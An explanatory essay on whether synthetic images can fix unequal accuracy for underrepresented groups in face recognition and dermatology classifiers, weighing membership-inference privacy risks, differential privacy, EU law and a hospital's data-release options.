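The synthetic faces in the highlighted row cut the variation in accuracy between groups to about a third of that with WebFace, but did so by lowering accuracy for every group. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points for Caucasian faces, nearly ten each for Asian and Indian faces, and 7.2 for African faces. With WebFace, even the lowest-scoring group reached 81.8%, higher than any group scored with these balanced synthetic sets.

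The Arc2Face version lost less accuracy, but it became unreliable on a harder benchmark, IJB-C. Korshunov and colleagues found that, at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 10,000, software trained on 16 images per identity recognised 68.9% of genuine matches, while software trained on 32 recognised 9.0%. Results with real data also varied, from 89.5% after training on WebFace to 15.9% with CASIA-WebFace. Good accuracy on an even mix of matching and non-matching pairs therefore doesn't show that a system would work at the strict thresholds used for security.

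These are small research models. The best systems now come close to 99.9% accuracy at close range across skin tones, ages and genders, according to a Michigan State University computer scientist quoted in Science News. Those systems learn from millions of real faces, often collected without consent. Researchers hope to pretrain on synthetic faces and then fine-tune on real faces from people who have consented.

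### Pretraining on a wider range of faces

Face researchers had already tried this order. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) describes pretraining on racially balanced synthetic faces and then fine-tuning on real ones, partly because synthetic portraits look cleaner than everyday photographs.

Chang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data*, obtained more varied faces from a GAN without retraining it. Their method searches for inputs that yield uncommon combinations of features. It scores each face against text descriptions of skin tone, gender presentation, age and hair length, and sorts the faces into a grid with one cell per combination. It then adjusts the inputs to fill empty cells or improve the faces in filled ones. The search raised the share of dark-skinned faces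 to 25.2%, from 9.4% with random sampling.

They pretrained a recogniser on 50,000 such faces, each with several variations, and then trained it on real photographs. They treated the benchmark's African and Caucasian labels as dark and light skin, only a rough substitute for measuring skin tone.

| Real training data | Synthetic pretraining | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | None | 88.08% | 94.05% |
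| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | Random faces | 88.69% | 94.67% |
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | Varied faces | 88.94% | 94.62% |
| BUPT, balanced | None | 96.22% | 97.58% |
| BUPT, balanced | Varied faces | 96.32% | 97.80% |

Both groups improved, so this was not levelling down. Random synthetic faces accounted for 0.61 of the 0.86 points gained on dark-skinned faces, and the search for varied faces added only 0.25 points, or about 15 of 6,000 pairs. Training on the balanced real collection instead added eight points, though that collection is also several times larger. This result makes the balanced baseline in Atzori and colleagues' study look weak, because that baseline also came from the BUPT collection but reached only 72.7% on African faces with 10,000 identities.

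Chang and colleagues also found that giving more weight to difficult images improved accuracy on dark-skinned faces more than synthetic pretraining did. With real photographs alone, switching from a standard training loss to AdaFace, which emphasises hard images, raised accuracy from 79.7% to 88.1%. Synthetic pretraining with the standard loss raised it to 82.8%. Combining the two raised it to 88.9%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than AdaFace without synthetic data.

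### When reweighting runs out of examples

Reweighting needs some real examples. Basu and colleagues tested what happens when there are almost none, using CelebA and a classifier that detects blond hair. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so an ordinary classifier often misclassifies them.

They fine-tuned generators separately for blond and non-blond men and women, dividing each group into clusters of similar images. They generated 5,000 faces per group, kept the 75% that best matched the label and the group's real photographs, and trained a classifier on those. They then froze everything except the classifier's last layer and retrained that layer on the real photographs. This lets the classifier adjust to real images without relearning the link between blond hair and women in its frozen layers.

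The main alternative was Group-DRO, a reweighting method that concentrates training on whichever group currently has the largest error. The table gives accuracy on CelebA as published and on a version in which 99.9% of the training images followed the usual link between hair colour and gender.

| Method | Worst group, original | Average, original | Worst group, 99.9% biased | Average, 99.9% biased |
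|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 94.9% | 31.7% | 67.3% |
| Group-DRO | 88.9% | 92.9% | 27.2% | 75.2% |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion, then real | 76.4% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 84.7% |
| Clustered generators, then real | 84.1% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 85.9% |

On the original data, reweighting beat synthetic pretraining on both measures. The smallest group had 1,387 real images, which was evidently enough for reweighting to work. The ordinary classifier's 94.9% must be an average that gives larger groups more weight, because four equally weighted groups cannot average more than 87% if one of them scores 47.8%. If the other rows use the same average, synthetic pretraining lowered accuracy for the larger groups while raising it by 36 points for the worst-served one.

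The order reversed at 99.9% bias, where Group-DRO fell to 27.2% on the worst group and synthetic pretraining held at 81.8%. Basu and colleagues had too few images of blond men to train a generator, so they made synthetic ones with the generator for blond women. Unmodified Stable Diffusion did nearly as well, at 77.1%, which suggests that most of the missing information came from the public images it was trained on, which Group-DRO did not have.

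Stable Diffusion was trained on many images of blond men, but probably on few of reliably diagnosed melanomas on dark skin. The hospital's thirty photographs of dark skin may be too few for reweighting to work well, and the hospital can't assume that a public generator will make up for the shortage.

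## What unequal accuracy means for sharing private data

A hospital that shares data to help its dark-skinned patients may have to put their privacy at greater risk than other patients'. Patients in a small group are easier to single out, so to protect them the hospital has to limit how much anyone can learn from each photograph. When few photographs show dark skin, a classifier trained under that limit learns little about it and is less accurate for dark-skinned patients. If this reasoning holds, the hospital can't give these patients both the same privacy and the same accuracy as everyone else.

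### Are patients in small groups easier to single out?

The attacker's advantage measures how well a membership inference attack tells people who were in the training data from those who were not:

advantage = Pr[guess "in" | in] − Pr[guess "in" | out]

An attacker's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. If half the people are in the data, an attacker with an advantage of 0.7 is right 85% of the time.

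In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) measured the advantage for individual people in Texas hospital records and American census records. They trained three tabular data generators on 1,000 real records at a time and gave the attacker 1,000 synthetic records. In each dataset, they targeted five random people and five with rare or extreme values, such as a very high hospital bill or an unusually severe illness. The attacker knew the training method and had 10,000 similar records to train imitation generators.

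The attack did little better than guessing against random people, but its average advantage was above 0.2 for four of the five unusual hospital patients. For one patient, it was above 0.995 when the synthetic records came from CTGAN, a GAN for tables. Publishing those records revealed that patient's presence almost as surely as publishing the real ones. Which people were most at risk depended on the generator and on the statistics the attacker chose, so a hospital could not have known in advance which patients to protect.

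These people were outliers, but a dark-skinned patient with a typical melanoma may not be. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) compared whole groups in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*. They trained classifiers on artificial data with 2,500 examples of one group and between 100 and 2,500 of a second group that was also harder to learn. The smaller the second group was, the more exposed its members were compared with members of the first. But the differences were on the order of one percentage point, far smaller than those for the outliers.

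Some attacks exaggerate the difference in exposure between groups. Kulynych and colleagues ran several on a model that ignored its training data and so could reveal nothing about it. One attack, which uses knowledge of the training set to choose the best threshold for each group, still measured an exposure of 4% for a group of 50. With so few examples, some threshold always separated members from non-members by luck. An early version of their paper had a similar flaw.

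Images show the same tendency. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) describes an experiment with ten categories of everyday pictures. Pictures of cars were less vulnerable than average when the categories were the same size, but became steadily more vulnerable as the researchers removed car pictures from the training set. This suggests that scarcity itself is a cause. Minority groups in a collection of face photographs were also more vulnerable. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports higher leakage for minority subgroups in every dataset it covers.

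All three of those studies tested attacks on classifiers. The evidence on image generators concerns small datasets more than small groups. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) review it in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*. They cite one study in which diffusion models memorised brain scans and chest X-rays more readily than a GAN did, especially when there were few training scans. In another, researchers detected memorisation of about 37% of patients' scans. Kumarasinghe and colleagues know of no comparable measurement for skin lesions. Dark-skinned patients therefore probably face a higher risk, but its size is unknown.

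### What protection costs a small group

Differential privacy limits how much any one photograph can affect the published results, but it can still allow people to learn about the group. Suppose a hospital has 960 photographs of light skin and 40 of dark skin, and publishes the share of each group that shows an ulcer. One photograph can change the light-skin share by about 0.1 percentage points and the dark-skin share by 2.5. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size equal to those amounts. For dark skin, this adds modestly to the uncertainty already present. If the true share is half, chance variation in which 40 patients came to the clinic gives the figure a standard error of 7.9 points.

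If the hospital instead publishes 100 such figures and splits the same privacy budget equally among them, the noise in each grows a hundredfold. It reaches about 10 points for light skin and 250 for dark skin, which makes the dark-skin figures useless. Training a large network on private photographs is more like publishing 100 figures than one, because the network has to learn so much. Pretraining on public images can largely avoid the extra loss of accuracy for small groups, as it did in the large chest X-ray experiments.

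The guarantee also limits how unequal the exposure can be. Under a budget of ε, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, ignoring δ. That is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. The gap between groups can therefore be large only when ε is large, because a small ε keeps everyone's exposure low.

Code that departs from the theory can void the privacy protection, and outliers are the most exposed. When Stadler and colleagues tested public versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, the attacker's advantage over two of the five hospital outliers was above 0.9, while the theory allowed about 0.1. Both programs had read the range of each column and the list of possible categories directly from the private data, so one patient with a rare value visibly changed the output. Supplying that information from elsewhere fixed most of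 the leak. A private generator of skin images could leak in the same way if its list of diagnoses came from the hospital's records, because a very rare disease would be on the list only if some patient had it.

Measures meant to help a small group can also increase its privacy risk. If the hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic images, half of each skin tone, it releases about 12 synthetic images for every real photograph of dark skin and one for every two real photographs of light skin. A generator that sometimes copies its training images then has many more chances to copy a given dark-skinned patient's photograph than a given light-skinned patient's. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* describes some fairness methods for classifiers that lowered the risk for particular subgroups and others that shifted it unevenly. Kulynych and colleagues proved that making a model treat groups alike protects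 only against attackers who look at the feature it has equalised.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because hospitals have alternatives to differential privacy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* concludes that differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy for underrepresented groups, and strict privacy budgets on a small image collection usually will. A hospital can instead control who sees patients' photographs, which adds no noise, or recruit more dark-skinned patients. Recruitment is the only remedy that improves both privacy and accuracy, because a larger group is less exposed and easier to learn from.

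### When synthetic diversity replaces recruitment

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a generator can make a dataset look balanced in an afternoon. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) call superficial balance of this kind "diversity-washing". One example they give is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 computer-made faces. Its designers built the faces from scans of 511 real people, or about 200 faces per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women or of Arab, Hispanic and Indian people of either sex. The designers varied hair, expression and clothing, but published little about how they chose those features or how common those features are among real people.

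A dataset can also look diverse without being diverse. When Whitney and Norman requested people of random race from Synthesis AI, a commercial face generator, it produced equal numbers of men and women, but most of them were white. The generator had few ways of producing Black women or people of Asian or Middle Eastern descent.

Their second concern is consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies such as the photo-storage business Everalbum delete models trained on data they had collected deceptively. To enforce such an order, officials have to trace which data went into which model. Synthetic data adds a step between the original data and the model, and a company may keep no record of that step. Similarly, a hospital can delete a photograph when a patient withdraws consent, but it can't recall synthetic images that other people have downloaded.

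Whitney and Norman argue from examples and legal practice, and don't measure whether diversity-washed data produced worse classifiers. The evidence on that is mixed, since synthetic images of underrepresented groups have sometimes helped. They accept some uses of synthetic data. One of them made synthetic faces to test face recognition software, and they consider that use justified because it could keep unfounded claims about the software out of criminal trials.

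Van Breugel and van der Schaar make the best case for synthetic data. Real data may be scarce or may not exist, and synthetic data can then improve predictions for small subgroups. For example, a hospital might find only three patients with a very rare cancer on dark skin in ten years of recruiting. They also suggest using synthetic data to support recruitment, because developers can test where a classifier might fail and then decide which real data are worth paying for.

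The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about replacing patient recruitment with synthetic images and the other is about supplementing it. When synthetic images replace recruitment, the developer saves money on recruiting patients and confirming their diagnoses, and can advertise a balanced dataset, while dark-skinned patients bear the risks. The few whose photographs trained the generator risk losing privacy, and future dark-skinned patients risk medical harm if the images are wrong. Such errors are hard to notice because there are few real photographs to test on.

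Recruitment can also harm patients. Whitney and Norman warn that making a marginalised community more visible to those who collect data has often harmed it, even when the purpose was to help. They propose that communities create synthetic data about themselves and keep control of it. A hospital could adopt a modest version of this by giving a panel of dark-skinned patients the power to refuse a data release.

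### A release that states its limits

In November 2026, Kumarasinghe and colleagues published 275,472 synthetic images of skin lesions. They generated the images with a diffusion model trained on 8,012 dermatoscopic photographs from ISIC's 2018 collection. Users of the model can specify only a diagnosis. The researchers warn that they did not test fairness, that the images have no skin-tone labels or privacy guarantee, and that the images are unsuitable for clinical diagnosis or for training outside research.

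Without skin-tone labels, users can't pick out the images of dark skin or easily tell how many there are. There may be very few. Software estimated that under 1% of patients in ISIC's 2020 collection had dark skin. If the same were true of the 2018 collection, fewer than about 80 of the generator's training photographs would show dark skin. Although the synthetic set is 34 times as large as the real one, it contains no data from additional patients.

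The privacy risk is low here because the original photographs are already public. Kumarasinghe and colleagues score each synthetic image by its similarity to the nearest training photograph, with an exact copy scoring 1. They found that 754 images (0.27%) scored 0.95 or more, compared with 3.5% of real photographs that the generator had never seen. On average, the synthetic images are not suspiciously close to the originals. A hospital that used the same method on private photographs would need a better privacy test.

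But copies of a handful of patients' images barely change an average score. Planting 80 exact copies among 8,012 synthetic images changed the average by 0.0013, three or four times its usual variation. Ten copies would change it by about 0.00016, too little to notice. A filter that removes individual images does better only if it is strict. At a cut-off of 0.97, the filter removed seven images from the whole pool and missed about 90% of pairs of real photographs that showed the same lesion, so a recognisable picture of someone's lesion could pass.

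Developers often keep the version of a generator with the best FID, a measure of image quality. Of the 16 settings that Kumarasinghe and colleagues tried, the one with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs. A hospital that chooses by image quality alone may therefore choose the least private version.

The release includes the similarity score of every image, so users can set their own cut-off. A hospital could do the same and also report the number of real patients each group is based on.

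### What European law allows

European law directly addresses the choice between real and synthetic data for only one purpose, detecting and correcting bias. Photographs of skin disease are health data, a "special category" that organisations may use under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, only on specific grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created one such ground by letting providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

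*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since extended this permission by adding Article 4a to the Act. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. According to the regulation's explanatory text, the legal ground now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems and models, exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

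According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers may still use sensitive data only if the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The law firm DLA Piper describes the conditions as cumulative, so a developer has to meet all of them. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists further safeguards, including pseudonyms, access controls, limits on passing the data on and timely deletion. Orrick adds that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias.

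Much depends on how the word "effectively" in the law is read. A developer has a good argument for using real photographs to detect bias against dark-skinned patients, since tests on synthetic and real melanoma images have disagreed about which skin types are served worst. The argument is less certain for correcting bias. Synthetic images have sometimes raised accuracy on dark skin, so a developer would probably need to try them and show that they fell short, which requires some real photographs of dark skin for testing. The law therefore makes synthetic data the first option to consider, but not a complete substitute for real data.

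Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, not training a classifier in general, and a hospital that gives a developer access to photographs still needs its own legal ground for doing so. Most duties for high-risk systems also begin later. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that have their own safety laws, which would normally include medical devices. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

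Outliers also matter when judging whether synthetic images count as anonymous. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructed outliers from synthetic tables whose makers relied on similarity checks for privacy. The paper concludes that such data fail at least two tests set by the EU's former advisory body on data protection, which concern singling a person out and linking records about the same person. It also notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, has stressed the need to protect outliers. A hospital that relies on a good average score could overlook patients who are outliers.

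### One hospital's decision

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 dermatology photographs, one per patient, and 40 show dark skin. An outside team wants to build a classifier that separates cancers from harmless lesions. The hospital could publish synthetic images, publish a classifier, or let the team work with the real photographs under supervision on the hospital's computers.

The hospital needs to estimate accuracy for future patients, and 40 people are a small sample. If it trains on 20 of the dark-skin photographs and tests on the other 20, an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of 9.6 points. Swapping the halves and pooling the results reduces that to about 6.8. Comparing two classifiers on the same patients makes the estimated difference more precise, but still leaves a wide range. If a classifier trained on synthetic images and the real-data baseline disagree on six of the 40 patients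 and each is right on three of those, the measured change is zero, with a 95% range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 12. The hospital could detect a very large loss of accuracy for dark-skinned patients, but it couldn't promise that there would be no loss.

The privacy risk is to these 40 people themselves, so the hospital can measure it more precisely. It could train the generator 100 times, each time on a random half of the photographs, and attack the output of each run. Each patient would be in about half of the training sets, so the hospital could estimate the attack's advantage against that patient with a standard error of at most 0.1. The result covers only the attacks that the hospital tries. A single training run would take far less computing, but the hospital would learn much less from it. If the attack identified none of 20 dark-skin training photographs, the true rate for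 such photographs could still be as high as 14%.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes a suitable audit, though it was designed for text. The auditor draws targets from a chosen group and measures how closely the released data resemble each one, adjusting for how close they would be anyway. The hospital should also run its attack on a generator that never saw its photographs. Any exposure measured there is a false alarm of the kind Kulynych and colleagues found.

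| Option | What to measure first | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Sensitivity and specificity on real photographs of each skin tone, compared with the real-data baseline; attack success for each group and for the most exposed patients; dermatologists' ratings of the dark-skin images | That all the dark-skin images derive from 40 patients; which public images the generator learned from; ε and what counts as one record, or that there is no guarantee; how the hospital recorded skin tone |
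| Classifier | The same scores at the threshold clinics will use; attack success against the classifier, by group | The number of dark-skinned patients in training and testing, with intervals for each score; uses for which the evidence is too thin |
| Supervised access | The same accuracy and attack tests on any model before it leaves the hospital; a log of who opened which photographs | Who had access, for what purpose and on what terms; what the hospital told patients; the team's results by skin tone |

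Synthetic images are the most useful release for outsiders, who can train any classifier on them, but the hospital can't take them back if a better attack appears. Chung and colleagues found that releasing only a classifier isn't always safer, so the hospital has to test both. A classifier also performs only one task, and a clinic that finds it unreliable on dark skin can't examine or improve the training data.

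Supervised access looks like the best first choice for this hospital. The team would train and test on real photographs of dark skin, which are the hospital's scarcest data. If five similar hospitals ran the same classifier on their own patients, their combined 200 photographs of dark skin would reduce the standard error to about three points. The hospital could then publish the classifier if it passed both the accuracy tests and the attacks. However, supervision takes staff and time, only a few teams can take part, and their members see patients' photographs. Synthetic images could still help teams write and check their software before they arrive.

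If the hospital can't afford supervision, or dozens of teams want the data, synthetic images may be the only practical option. Before testing, it should then set limits on the loss of accuracy and the advantage to an attacker that it would accept for dark-skinned patients. Dermatologists should also review every image of dark skin before release. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite a study in which training on only the images that pediatric dermatologists had approved worked better than training on the full set. The gain was largest for dark-skinned patients, though there were only seven of them.

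Forty people are also few enough to ask individually for permission to share their photographs. If 25 agreed, the outside team would have 25 real examples of dark skin. If someone refuses, the hospital should also leave their photographs out of the generator's training data, since making synthetic images from a photograph still uses it.
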